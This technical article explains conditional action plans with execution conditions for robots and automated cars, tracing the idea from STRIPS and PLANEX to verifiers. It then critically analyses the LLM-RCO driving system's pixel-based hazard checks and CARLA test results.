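# Conditional action plans with execution conditions for safety-critical control

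## Plans, conditions and the gap between planning and acting

A conditional action plan is a sequence of actions, each with its own condition, and the controller may start an action only if its condition holds at that time. Such plans suit automated cars and mobile robots, which often have to decide on several steps in advance. A step that looked safe during planning may be dangerous by the time it is due to start.

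An automated car comes up behind a stopped van and plans three actions: slow down, change to the left lane, accelerate. The left lane is empty when the car makes the plan, but slowing takes two or three seconds, and in that time a motorcycle comes up on the left. If the car simply carries out the next action, it will steer into the motorcycle. The plan can prevent this by attaching the condition "the left lane is clear beside and behind the car" to the lane change and requiring the car to confirm it with new camera and radar data first. The motorcycle violates the condition, so the car stays in its lane.

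### Why plan ahead at all

There are two reasons to store a plan, even though deciding afresh at every moment would be the simplest way to close the gap between planning and acting. First, some actions make sense mainly as preparation for later ones, such as slowing down behind the van before the lane change. Second, a controller works in short, regular steps and has to send a command to the motors or brakes at each one, but the program that decides what to do often needs longer than a step, especially when it is a language model.

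In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured 89 milliseconds for one call to LMDrive, a driving agent that contains a seven-billion-parameter language model. The simulator expects a command every 50 milliseconds, so LMDrive calls its model on every second step and repeats the previous command in between. Li and colleagues then tested a faster controller of their own, both with a new command at every step and with repeated commands. It completed 94.0% of the route on average with new commands and 82.1% with repeated ones, even though the repeated commands ignored at most the latest tenth of a second. With new commands, it also ran about a third fewer red lights per kilometre. The overall driving score barely changed, because more driving also brought more infractions. The repeated-command version was run only once.

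Models that reason before they answer are even slower. *FlashDrive* (2026) reports that the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 takes 717 milliseconds per decision on a workstation graphics card. The paper's shortcuts speed up a ten-billion-parameter model of this type from 1.4 to 6.6 decisions a second. In the highway planner *REINS* (2026), asking GPT-4o for a new driving rule and checking the reply takes 1.59 seconds on average, or about eight control steps at five steps a second. The wait can be far longer on the small computers that robots carry. In *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (Iqbal, 2026), the language model Qwen3-4B read corridor signs for a simulated robot, and its full reasoning could take most of a minute on an onboard computer. But when the model answered at once, the robot entered a closed corridor in about one mission in four, compared with about one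 in a hundred with full reasoning.

Engineers are closing part of this gap. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes a language-based driving planner that produces ten plans a second, including reasoning. It can generate a valid trajectory in a single pass, and it reasons beforehand only as far as time allows. But even a plan produced quickly must stay valid until its last step. *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (2026) compares the search time of a route-search algorithm that needs only milliseconds with how long the resulting plans stayed valid. On one map, planning took longer than the plan stayed valid in 0.6% of the test cases. On two harder maps, the shares were 10.8% and 11.1%. A robot that responds to every expired plan by searching again can get stuck in such cases, because each new plan expires before the robot can start it.

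### The basic loop

The *planner* is the component that proposes actions, whether a search algorithm or a language model. An *action* is anything the controller can start as a unit, such as a lane change or two seconds of braking. An *execution condition* is a statement about the world, attached to a planned action, that must be judged true before the action runs. The *verifier* checks this condition against current sensor data and allows or blocks the action. Blocking an action is called a *veto*. After a veto, the controller usually runs a *fallback action*, a simple action that its designers prepared in advance, such as braking or holding still. It may also start *replanning*, which means discarding the rest of the plan and making a new one from the current situation.

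Put together, the parts make a short loop:

```
plan = empty
repeat until the goal is reached:
    if plan is empty: plan = planner(current situation)
    take the next (condition, action) pair from plan
    if verifier(condition, newest sensor data) is true: run action
    else: run fallback action; plan = empty
```

*Combating Partial Perception Deficit in Autonomous Driving with Multimodal LLM Commonsense* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents LLM-RCO, a driving system built on condition-action pairs of this kind.

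Separating the verifier from the planner helps because the verifier's task is much narrower. The planner must work out what a car should do behind a stopped van, which is an open-ended problem. The verifier only has to check whether the left lane is clear, a yes-or-no question that a small program may be able to answer within one control step. The slow planner therefore runs once per plan, and the fast verifier runs once per action.

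The third line of the loop poses a difficulty because the world keeps changing while the planner works. Something has to drive the car in the meantime, which is one reason to prepare a fallback beforehand. In the tests of *REINS*, the simulator's clock stopped during the call to GPT-4o. On a real road, the design has a cautious, already verified fallback drive the car for the eight or so control steps that the call takes.

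### Preconditions, branches and gates

The idea of tying a condition to an action goes back to STRIPS, a planning program for Shakey, a wheeled robot about the size of a small refrigerator that pushed boxes around rooms at the Stanford Research Institute. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, described each action by a precondition, which says when the action is applicable, and by two lists of effects. The delete list holds the statements that may stop being true, and the add list holds those that become true. For pushing a box the description runs:

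```
push(k, m, n)      push object k from place m to place n
  precondition:    object k is at m, and the robot is at m
  delete list:     robot at m; object k at m
  add list:        robot at n; object k at n
```

STRIPS built a plan by searching for an action whose add list would bring the goal nearer, taking that action's precondition as a new subgoal, and repeating this until it reached preconditions that already held. A precondition counted as true if a theorem prover could derive it from a model of the rooms, and during planning an action's effects changed only that model. Three small tasks took between 66 and 123 seconds of computing time. This delay did no harm because the world was assumed to change only through the planned actions. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) lists this assumption among the system's limits, along with the assumption that actions took effectively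 no time.

Shakey's real rooms did not oblige, and the state after an action often differed from the one that the planner had expected. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, therefore added a second program, PLANEX1, which tested conditions again before each step. It looked further ahead than the loop above. For every step *i* it computed a set of statements, the kernel *K*<sub>i</sub>, on which the whole rest of the plan depended:

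*K*<sub>i</sub> = (what the precondition of step *i* needs) ∪ (*K*<sub>i+1</sub> minus what step *i* itself adds)

The calculation works backwards from the goal. In the car's plan, slowing down does not clear the left lane, so "the left lane is clear" belongs to the kernels of both steps. A car that tested kernels could detect the motorcycle before braking for a lane change it could not make.

Lascarides, in her Edinburgh lecture slides *Planning and acting in the real world*, distinguishes action monitoring, which checks only the next action, from plan monitoring, which checks the whole remaining plan. Plan monitoring gives earlier warning but requires more sensing, and it can raise the alarm over problems that will have passed by the time they matter. Boutilier (2013), in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, calculates the value of checking a precondition. In the simplest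 case, it is the probability that the precondition has failed, multiplied by how much better the best repaired plan is than the plan that remains after running into the failure. If a road is closed one day in ten and knowing in time saves half an hour, the check is worth three minutes. When the failure is a collision, the loss is so large that a check just before the action is nearly always worthwhile, and the remaining decision is how much to monitor earlier.

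STRIPS produced only linear sequences of actions. Fikes and Nilsson left conditional branching to future work, and later planners took it up in the field now called contingent planning. The textbook slides *Planning and Acting* represent such a plan as "if C then PlanA else PlanB". Their example plan is to check a tyre, inflate it if it is intact, and otherwise call the breakdown service.

That C looks much like an execution condition, but it serves as a *branch*, which chooses between prepared plans, so the robot has a next step towards some goal whichever way the test comes out. An execution condition is a *gate*, which only permits or blocks one action. If it blocks the action, the plan has no next step, and the controller is left with its fallback and whatever the planner can then produce. A gate can be written as a branch with the fallback in its "else" part, and the two may look the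 same in code, but they need different amounts of preparation. A branching plan needs a worked-out continuation for every outcome, so ten yes-or-no tests in a row can require up to 1,024 continuations. According to the slides, the method takes a lot of work because it plans for many unlikely cases. A gate needs only one statement per action, but the work of finding an alternative is left until the action is blocked, when there may be little time for it.

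Practical systems can have both branches and execution conditions. PLEXIL (2021), a plan language that began with researchers at NASA and Carnegie Mellon University, provides if-then-else for branches. It also lets the programmer give any step a precondition, often a check that the step is safe, and aborts the step if the precondition is false. Industrial control implements execution conditions in hardware. LibreTexts' *Permissive and Interlock Circuits* describes permissives, which are switch contacts in series that must all be closed before a furnace burner can start, and interlocks, which are contacts that keep a motor's forward and reverse circuits from switching on together.

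### Three links between a passed check and a safe action

When the verifier lets an action run, the controller is relying on an argument that leads from a sensor reading to a safe outcome. Say the sensors take their reading at time *t* and the action ends at time *e*. The argument has three links:

1. "Judged true" must mean true. If the verifier passes the condition, the condition holds at *t*.
2. "True when checked" must mean true while the action runs. If the condition holds at *t*, it goes on holding until *e*.
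3. "Condition true" must mean that the action is safe. If the condition holds from *t* to *e*, the action does no harm.

An unsafe action can get past the verifier in three ways: the verifier passes a false condition, a true condition stops holding too soon, or the action causes harm although the condition held throughout. If these have probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and *p*<sub>3</sub>, the probability that an unsafe action gets past the verifier is at most *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + *p*<sub>3</sub>. Reducing one term does not reduce the other two. For example, even a perfect radar does not prevent harm from a hazard that the condition omits.

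A *false pass* occurs when a verifier judges a false condition true and so allows an action in a situation the condition was meant to exclude. A *false veto* blocks an action whose condition holds. It delays progress, and it is only as harmless as the fallback. For example, a car that brakes for no reason on a motorway endangers the car behind. A worked example in Fikes contains a false pass. PLANEX1 tested its statements against the robot's stored model, which listed a closed door as open, and the robot set off for that door. Newer sensor data would have helped, but sensors also err, and Fikes and Nilsson note that their monitor treated the feedback from the robot's sensors as correct.

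A condition is *checkable* if the available sensors can determine whether it holds in the time available. A rear radar may be able to check that "the left lane is clear for 30 metres behind the car", but the car's sensors cannot check that "the driver behind will make room". A verifier can only guess whether the second condition holds or leave it *undecided*, meaning that the evidence so far has not verified it as either true or false.

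A condition can also be true when it is checked and become false a moment later, even if the verifier made no mistake. For example, the motorcycle may arrive when the car is halfway across the lane marking, after the gate has already opened. Boutilier models this with outside events that destroy a precondition after the plan has established it, each with its own probability per step. *Approved Too Late* (2026), on language models that approve the actions of automated systems, counts an approval's age from the sensor reading rather than the verdict, because the condition can change at any time after the reading. If two seconds pass between the reading and the action, and the control period is a quarter of a second, the approval is eight control steps old when the action starts. The parts of a condition that safety depends on, such as a clear path, have to stay true, but other parts do not.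 Pushing a box away from *m*, for instance, is supposed to make "the box is at *m*" false.

An action can be unsafe even if its condition stays true throughout. A condition is *sound* if its truth guarantees, under stated assumptions, that the action is safe. Classical preconditions were not meant to guarantee this. In Fikes's example, the precondition for driving up to a box requires only that the box and the robot be in the same room. That was true, but the robot still ran into another box that was missing from its model. Adding "and nothing stands in the way" would cover this case but not others, such as a wet floor. Nobody can list everything that an action requires, a general difficulty that *Planning and Acting* calls by its usual name, the qualification problem. The definition of soundness therefore has to mention assumptions.

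There is a tradeoff between making an execution condition checkable and making it sound. For a four-second lane change, the condition "No vehicle will enter the left lane in the next four seconds" is close to sound, but no sensor can decide it. "The radar shows nothing within 30 metres behind" is easy to decide, but it is sound only if nothing beyond that range can arrive before the lane change ends. A motorcycle closing at 15 metres per second covers the 30 metres in two seconds, halfway through the lane change. For that closing speed, the condition would have to require at least 60 clear metres, and the radar would have to see that far.

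## A driving controller that attaches a condition to every action

Hu and colleagues built LLM-RCO around conditions that a computer can check quickly. The system takes control of a car that has lost part of its camera view, for example to dirt on a lens. Hu and colleagues argue that the standard response, stopping at once, defeats the purpose of the trip and may be unnecessary when the risk is small. A human driver with a smeared windscreen would think about what the smear might hide, then drive on carefully or stop for a better look. LLM-RCO uses language models to supply that kind of common sense.

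Its plan is a list of pairs:

*P* = [(*C*<sub>1</sub>, *A*<sub>1</sub>), (*C*<sub>2</sub>, *A*<sub>2</sub>), …, (*C*<sub>n</sub>, *A*<sub>n</sub>)]

Each *A* is a driving action and each *C* is its execution condition. The designers set a maximum for *n*, which is five in the paper's sample plan.

Four modules turn the damaged image into pedal and steering commands. The hazard inference module estimates what the gap in the image hides, and a short-term planner writes action-condition pairs. The action condition verifier checks each condition against the current images before its action starts. Finally, a safety constraint module adjusts the resulting commands.

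### From a gap in the image to a plan

For hazard inference, a language model that also accepts images receives a short video from the front camera. Black masks cover the missing regions, and red boxes outline them. The model answers three questions: which object a missing region probably hides, how that object is moving, and whether the car should stop or go on. In one sample answer, the model infers a probable oncoming motorcycle in the opposite lane and chooses to go on because the motorcycle would not be in the car's path.

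That choice selects one of two strategies. Under "move", the planner receives the left, front and right camera views, the suspected object and its motion, the car's speed and the direction of the route, and it writes several pairs for continuing to drive. Under "stop-observe-move", the car first stops for the fewest steps the planner estimates are necessary, then continues cautiously. The stop gives the cameras time to collect new frames, which may show a previously hidden pedestrian who has walked out from behind the gap.

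The planner has very few words for its conditions. A condition can require that the deficit is consistent, meaning that the same parts of the image are still missing, and that there is or is not an immediate hazard. The planner states the hazard part separately for the three views, which allows eight combinations. An action combines one of six driving behaviours, such as "move forward" or "change lane to the left", with one of six speed settings. The paper's sample plan looks like this:

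```
step   left view   front view   right view   action
1      no hazard   no hazard    no hazard    move forward, constant speed
2      no hazard   no hazard    no hazard    move forward, constant speed
3      no hazard   no hazard    no hazard    move forward, decelerate
4      hazard      no hazard    no hazard    stop, decelerate quickly
5      hazard      hazard       no hazard    stop, decelerate to zero
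```

The conditions in steps 1 to 3 are ordinary gates, which let the car drive on only if no view contains a hazard. In steps 4 and 5, the planner forecasts that something will approach from the left and uses that forecast as the condition for braking. If the hazard appears on the right instead, the condition in step 4 is false and, read literally, the gate blocks the braking. The car still brakes if stopping needs no condition, or if it brakes whenever a gate blocks an action.

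The language model mainly controls the car's speed, although its list of actions also includes turns and lane changes. The simulator's autopilot computes the steering from the next point on the route and carries out a turn or lane change only if the route calls for one. On one test route, about half of the model's speed choices were "constant speed", around 40% slowed the car and about 10% accelerated it. Despite its name, "constant speed" sets the throttle to 0.7 however fast the car is going, so a car at rest would start moving.

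To train and test hazard inference, Hu and colleagues made DriveLM-Deficit, a set of 53,895 video clips. They used an object detector to find and mask important objects in annotated driving videos. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2 Flash were good at guessing hidden traffic lights and stop signs but poor at pedestrians and bicycles. Both models often chose to stop when the car could have driven on. A version of the open model Qwen2-VL that Hu and colleagues trained on the clips did better on pedestrians and bicycles.

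The labels in this dataset have a weakness because they come from annotations of the unmasked video. A clip gets the label "stop-observe-move" if those annotations call for braking in the last frame, and "move" if they do not. If the mask hides a pedestrian who was waiting on the kerb, the label is "move", although a driver who could not see the pedestrian would have had good reason to slow down. The training therefore rewards guessing what is behind the mask instead of teaching the car how to drive without knowing what is there.

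### Two tests on pixels

The verifier applies two tests to the newest images. For consistency, it checks whether the missing regions have kept their number and position across frames. For an immediate hazard, it adds the area of the missing regions to the area of all detected road users and divides by the area of the image:

*r* = (missing pixels + road-user pixels) / (image width × image height)

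If *r* is greater than 0.05, the verifier reports an immediate hazard.

An image of 800 by 600 pixels has 480,000 pixels, so the threshold is 24,000. If a gap covers 12,000 pixels and a detected car covers another 14,300, the total is 26,300 pixels, or 0.055 of the image, which counts as a hazard. A pedestrian who covers 4,400 pixels in an image with no gaps and no other detected objects takes up 0.009 of the image, which is below the threshold.

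How far away is that pedestrian? InterFuser, one of the two driving programs that Hu and colleagues used in their tests, has cameras of exactly this size. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Enhanced Autonomous Driving Using Interpretable Sensor Fusion Transformer*, give their horizontal field of view as 100 degrees. In a simple camera model, an object *w* metres wide and *h* metres high at distance *d* then covers about

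336² × *w* × *h* / *d*² pixels.

A pedestrian 0.5 metres wide and 1.75 metres tall covers 4,400 pixels at a distance of 4.7 metres, and a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high covers 14,300 pixels at 4.6 metres. The two road users in the example are therefore almost equally close, but only the car counts as a hazard, and only because the gap adds to its area.

The pedestrian alone would reach the threshold at about two metres. A car travelling at 4 metres per second needs 2.7 metres to stop if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, so the warning would come too late. An oncoming bus, 2.5 metres wide and 3 metres high, would reach the threshold at about six metres, even if it stayed in its own lane and posed no danger. The rule can therefore veto an action because of the bus but let the car drive towards the pedestrian.

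Area is a poor measure of danger because it leaves out where a road user is going. A cyclist riding away and a cyclist about to cross can cover the same number of pixels. The rule also doesn't account for the car's speed or whether the road user is in the car's path. It can count only the road users that the detector finds, so the detector's errors add to its own.

The consistency test can also miss a cyclist on a collision course. Two road users heading for a collision at steady speeds keep the same bearing to each other, so in the image from a car driving straight ahead, a hidden cyclist on such a course stays in the same place and only grows. The missing region's number and position stay the same, so the consistency test detects no change, and the area test responds only once the region is large.

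Large gaps cause the opposite problem. A missing region of 155 by 155 pixels is enough to exceed the threshold. If dirt on the lens causes the gap, every condition that requires "no hazard" in that view stays false until somebody cleans the lens. The car then cannot carry out any "move" plan, even though the system was built to avoid needless stops.

The two driving programs that LLM-RCO takes over from already contain checks that measure space more directly. *TransFuser* (2022) describes a program that makes the car creep forward if it has not moved for 55 seconds, but cancels the creeping if the laser scanner detects anything in a small rectangle in front of the car. This is also an execution condition, and it applies to the space the car is about to enter. InterFuser predicts where other road users will be over the next second and calculates how many metres the car can drive along its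 path without meeting them. It then subtracts a safety margin and chooses the highest speed that keeps the car within the remaining distance. This check also depends on detection, and Shao and colleagues attribute 45% of the failures they analysed to undetected objects.

### Limits applied after the check

Once the verifier has passed an action, the safety constraint module can still change it. A language model receives a description of the weather, light, road and traffic and returns six limits. For an urban road in moderate rain with twelve moving objects nearby, the sample answer is:

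- a top speed of 40 kilometres per hour
- a following distance of 3 seconds
- an acceleration of at most 1.5 metres per second squared
- a deceleration of at most 3 metres per second squared
- a turning rate of at most 10 degrees per second
- a braking distance of 25 metres

The module then uses fixed formulas to compare these limits with the car's measured motion and adjust the throttle, brake and steering. For example, it brakes harder if *v*²/(2*b*) exceeds the permitted braking distance, where *v* is the speed and *b* the maximum deceleration. At 40 kilometres per hour this distance is 20.6 metres. The module brakes harder under this rule only above 44 kilometres per hour, which is already over the speed limit in the same answer.

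The deceleration limit can reduce safety. If the car decelerates at more than 3 metres per second squared, the module eases the brake. This makes the ride smoother and may prevent a rear-end collision, but a car that has just detected a pedestrian ahead should brake as hard as it can. Since the module acts after the verifier, nothing checks whether the reduced braking is still adequate.

### The driving tests

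Hu and colleagues tested LLM-RCO in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on a set of routes called Longest6. *TransFuser* describes the set as the six longest routes in each of six simulated towns, 36 in all, averaging 1.5 kilometres. Traffic is dense because the simulator places a vehicle at every permitted starting point. Each route has its own combination of weather and light and includes staged dangers, such as pedestrians stepping out from behind obstacles.

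The main result is the driving score, which CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* defines for each route as the percentage completed multiplied by an infraction score. The infraction score starts at 1. Each collision with a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.5, each with a vehicle by 0.6 and each with a fixed object by 0.65. Running a red light multiplies it by 0.7 and running a stop sign by 0.8. A car that completes the whole route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

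In each test, Hu and colleagues masked one kind of object in the camera images: traffic lights, stop signs, pedestrians or bicycles. TransFuser or InterFuser drove the car, either alone or with LLM-RCO taking over. They ran the tests once without a time limit and once with a limit of 30 minutes of real time, including the time that the models took to compute. These are the driving scores, averaged over three runs, with a GPT model doing both the hazard inference and the planning:

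| Masked object | Driver | No limit: alone | No limit: with LLM-RCO | 30 minutes: alone | 30 minutes: with LLM-RCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | TransFuser | 4.88 | 10.97 | 17.89 | 18.58 |
| Traffic lights | InterFuser | 27.44 | 30.70 | 31.43 | 33.43 |
| Stop signs | TransFuser | 2.18 | 2.67 | 5.00 | 8.95 |
| Stop signs | InterFuser | 21.20 | 21.19 | 32.73 | 33.70 |
| Pedestrians | TransFuser | 0.32 | 1.87 | 7.48 | 9.94 |
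| Pedestrians | InterFuser | 15.12 | 19.99 | 16.12 | 18.79 |
| Bicycles | TransFuser | 6.54 | 9.07 | 6.43 | 26.26 |
| Bicycles | InterFuser | 36.47 | 41.80 | 31.29 | 32.88 |

LLM-RCO raised the score in 15 of these 16 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other, InterFuser with masked stop signs and no time limit. Hu and colleagues also ran every test with their specially trained Qwen2-VL model for hazard inference. Two of that version's scores, both under the time limit, fell below those of the driver alone. TransFuser with masked traffic lights went from 17.89 to 17.13, and InterFuser with masked stop signs went from 32.73 to 32.26. Although the trained model made better guesses about hidden objects, it did not improve driving overall, scoring higher than the GPT version in eight of the 16 cases and lower in the other eight.

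Most of the gains are small. InterFuser scored 71.30 with full vision and no time limit. Masking pedestrians lowered that score by 56 points, and LLM-RCO recovered five of them. On InterFuser, every gain is smaller than the larger of the two spreads that Hu and colleagues report across their runs. Nearly all the changes are improvements, which is some evidence that LLM-RCO helps, but no single InterFuser result would be convincing by itself.

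TransFuser leaves more room for improvement because it drove badly even with full vision, and a cautious second controller is bound to look useful beside a driver that often crashes. Hu and colleagues measured a score of 13.18 for it without a time limit, whereas the *TransFuser* paper reports 47.30 on the same set of routes. Stronger programs were also available. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) reports 69 for an improved TransFuser and 73 for an ensemble of them.

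The masks also make the tests easier than a real camera fault. A black region appears where there is a pedestrian or a traffic light, so the mask shows that something important is there, unlike dirt on a lens. Slowing down for every black region might have produced part of the gain without any inference about what the region hides. In the tests with masked traffic lights and signs, Hu and colleagues also left red-light and stop-sign violations out of the score, so driving through a hidden red light lowered the score only if the car then hit something.

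Under the time limit, TransFuser scored higher with masked traffic lights (17.89) than with full vision (13.52). The scoring multiplies penalties together, so a long drive with many infractions can score lower than a short one. *Multi-Modal Fusion Transformer for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2021) had already pointed out this effect on long routes. With full vision, TransFuser completed 97% of the route and ended with an infraction score of 0.14. If the infractions came at a steady rate, the same driving cut off halfway along the route would have kept an infraction score of about 0.36 and earned 18 points. With masked traffic lights, the car completed only 30% of the route and benefited from stopping early.

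Competitors in CARLA's public contest had learnt to exploit this by ending their runs early, so CARLA announced a new formula from March 2025. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the infraction score as 1/(1 + the sum of all penalties), with a penalty of 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for hitting a vehicle. At a steady rate of infractions, driving further now always raises the score. Driving much more slowly than the surrounding traffic is also penalised, which matters for a system that often stops.

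Under the time limit, TransFuser completed 97% of the route with full vision but only 30% to 38% with masks, even without LLM-RCO. The most likely explanation is that producing the masks took computing time, since TransFuser had no language model to wait for and drove faster with masks than without them when there was no limit. If so, this gap partly reflects the speed of the test software. Comparing driving with and without LLM-RCO is fairer, because both used masks.

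A driving program can also deal with a damaged view without a language model. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained to estimate how reliable each region of its camera and laser data is and to give less weight to the unreliable ones. On Longest6, it drove better than the comparison programs when the camera, the laser scanner or both were impaired. It also outputs an overall measure of uncertainty that signals severe damage. This approach needs no stored plan, so there are no old actions to check, but the driver still has to decide what to do when the uncertainty is high.

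### How much the verifier contributed

To find out what each module adds, Hu and colleagues started with the driver alone and switched the modules on one after another:

| Modules switched on | TransFuser: route completed | TransFuser: infraction score | TransFuser: driving score | InterFuser: route completed | InterFuser: infraction score | InterFuser: driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
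| None | 37.14% | 0.13 | 5.01 | 44.70% | 0.70 | 31.29 |
| Planner | 36.35% | 0.25 | 9.16 | 41.27% | 0.70 | 28.89 |
| + hazard inference | 36.35% | 0.42 | 15.27 | 41.19% | 0.75 | 30.89 |
| + verifier | 34.36% | 0.77 | 26.50 | 43.27% | 0.77 | 33.31 |
| + safety constraints | 33.77% | 0.80 | 27.08 | 42.92% | 0.78 | 32.88 |

On TransFuser, the verifier improved the score more than any other module, from 15.27 to 26.50. The car drove almost as far as before, so the gain came from fewer infractions. The infraction score rose from 0.42 to 0.77, which would correspond to a drop from about 1.7 collisions per route to about half a collision if all the infractions had been collisions with other vehicles.

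On InterFuser, the planner and hazard inference together left the score slightly below that of InterFuser driving alone. Adding the verifier raised it by 2.42 points, enough to put it above. One possible reason is that LLM-RCO overrides a driver that already checks the space ahead, so the new plans need their own check to replace it. The difference is too small to be sure, since scores in the full tests of the same scenario varied by about three points between runs.

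The paper's text calls the ablation scenario "motorcycle deficit", but the first and last InterFuser rows are identical to the bicycle results under the 30-minute limit, so this is the same scenario. LLM-RCO did best in this scenario. Its gain on TransFuser was almost 20 points, while the next largest gain in any test with the GPT model was six. Without the time limit, its gain on TransFuser with masked bicycles was only 2.5 points.

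Those two bicycle results are hard to reconcile. Under the time limit, TransFuser with LLM-RCO completed about a third of the route with an infraction score of 0.80. At a steady rate of infractions, its score for the whole route would be about 0.5. Without the limit, it finished the route but scored 0.09. Averages over 36 different routes need not follow such a simple rule, but the gap is wide enough to make the verifier's 11-point contribution a poor guide to other scenarios.

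The fixed order of the modules adds to the uncertainty. Hu and colleagues measured the verifier's effect only after adding the planner and hazard inference, and the safety constraints' effect only after adding the verifier. If they had added the constraints first, the constraints might have prevented some of the same collisions, and the verifier's share of the reduction in collisions would have been smaller. Comparing the verifier with one that blocks the same number of actions at random would help to show whether the pixel tests matter. Any veto interrupts an old plan, so even random vetoes might make the driving more cautious.

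The simulator pauses while the language model runs, as in the tests of *REINS*. This favours the system as a whole but may understate the verifier's value. The model's running time counts towards the 30-minute limit, so the trip ends sooner, but pedestrians do not move during the pause. On a real road, the scene would also change during planning and replanning, so the verifier would have more outdated actions to catch, and its pixel tests would have more chances to miss one.

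Hu and colleagues also varied the maximum number of steps in a plan, using TransFuser. A moderate increase could improve the driving score, especially with masked traffic lights and stop signs, where longer plans took the car further. At higher limits, infractions rose sharply and the score fell. A verifier that caught every outdated action would have vetoed the extra steps and lost time instead, so some unsafe actions evidently passed the check. It is less clear how many were unsafe because the plan was old, since travelling further also exposed the car to more traffic. Counting infractions per kilometre for each plan length would help to separate the two effects.

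## How a condition is judged true or false from sensor data

An execution condition must be judged true or false, but sensors deliver measurements, such as brightness values from a camera or distances and speeds from a radar. The verifier first turns this raw data into a quantity or a description, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle, and then applies a rule to decide whether the condition is true. Either step can produce an error. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, notes that fixed rules can give strong guarantees, but only if the estimates fed into them match the real situation.

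### A threshold on a measured quantity

The simplest rule compares a number with a limit, as LLM-RCO does with the share of the image that gaps and road users cover. A number closer to the actual danger is the braking that an object demands. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, use a braking controller that calculates this demand for every object within 80 metres in a corridor 2.4 metres wide ahead of the car. For a stationary object at distance *r* and a car travelling at speed *v*, the demand is

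*d* = *v*² / (2(*r* − 2 − 0.4*v*)).

The 2 is the gap in metres that the car should leave, and 0.4 seconds is the reaction time. The controller slows the car if the largest demand reaches 1.0 metres per second squared, brakes hard if it reaches 3.5, and otherwise keeps the speed. At 10 metres per second, a stationary object reaches the limit for slowing at 56 metres and the limit for hard braking at 20.3 metres. At that speed, the execution condition for "keep speed" is therefore roughly "nothing stands in the corridor within 56 metres".

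A single camera does not measure *r*, so the program has to estimate it. A detector draws a box around each object, and the program calculates the distance from where the box's bottom edge meets the road and from the box's height, using a typical height for that type of object. A car 20 metres away requires a deceleration of 3.6 metres per second squared, so the program should brake hard. If the program estimates the distance as 22 metres, the required deceleration falls to 3.1 and its own car only slows down. Estimates of closing speed are even more sensitive to small errors. If a box grows from 50 to 51 pixels in a tenth of a second, the estimated time to collision is five seconds. If the detector draws the second box one pixel taller, at 52 pixels, the estimate falls to two and a half seconds.

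Pham Cong and colleagues measured this sensitivity by shifting the image by one pixel, which changes nothing about the road. The controller chose a different action on about 1% of frames, but on 10% to 23% of the frames where the original action had just changed. A threshold is therefore least reliable when the verdict is close to changing.

A verifier can report both its verdict and how far the measurement lies from the limit. Wan and colleagues give the example of a gripper that must close within 0.25 metres of a table. Closing at 0.1 metres gives a margin of +0.15, and closing at 0.3 metres gives −0.05. If the margin is close to zero, a small measurement error could reverse the verdict.

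Designers can also move the threshold to make one kind of error rarer, at the price of the other. Suppose a lane change needs 60 clear metres behind the car, and the radar's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 metres. A true gap of 58 metres makes the condition false, and a true gap of 62 metres makes it true:

| Radar reading required | False passes at 58 m | False vetoes at 62 m |
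|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 62 m | 2.3% | 50.0% |
| 64 m | 0.13% | 84.1% |

Each step down the table reduces false passes but increases false vetoes. Only better information reduces both. For example, with half the radar error and a required reading of 61 metres, the false pass rate would be 0.13% and the false veto rate 15.9%. The choice of threshold depends on the consequences of each error. If a false pass may cause a collision and a false veto means a few more seconds behind a van, a generous margin is worthwhile.

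Engineers can set the margin using conformal prediction, a method that Wan and colleagues describe. They run the estimator on cases with known answers, record its errors and use a high quantile of those errors as the margin. For the radar above, 95% of readings overstate the gap by less than 3.3 metres, so the verifier would require 63.3 metres. This margin protects the car only in conditions like those of the recordings, so one based on dry weather may be too small in heavy rain.

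### Asking a vision-language model

Household robots need conditions that don't obviously reduce to a number, such as "the cup is on the table". A vision-language model, the kind of model LLM-RCO uses to infer hidden hazards, can judge such conditions directly. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026) describes VAP-TAMP, a robot controller built around this ability.

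In VAP-TAMP, a classical planner produces a plan in which each action has preconditions and effects, as in STRIPS. To pick up a cup, for example, the cup must be on the table and within reach, and the robot's hand must be empty. Before the action, the system turns each precondition into a yes-or-no question and sends it to Google's Gemini model with a new camera image. After the action, it sends questions about the expected effects, such as whether the robot is holding the cup. If the answer is "no", the system corrects its stored model of the room and the planner makes a new plan from the corrected model.

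The model's answers come without a reliable measure of confidence. VAP-TAMP therefore asks each question in five wordings, such as "Is the cup on the table?" and "Is the cup sitting on the table?", and takes agreement as a sign of confidence. If the answers agree, it also asks whether the view shows enough to decide. Otherwise the model suggests a direction, such as left, above or closer, and the robot moves there for another look:

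```
repeat up to K + 1 times:
    ask the question in five wordings about the current image
    verdict = majority answer
    if the answers agree and the model calls the view sufficient:
        return verdict
    ask the model for a better direction, move there, take a new image
return verdict
```

When the attempts run out, the last line returns the latest majority, even if the vote was three to two and the model had classified the view as insufficient. The procedure can return only true or false, so it cannot report a condition as undecided. The robot's final move also does little to improve the result, because no vote uses the image taken after it.

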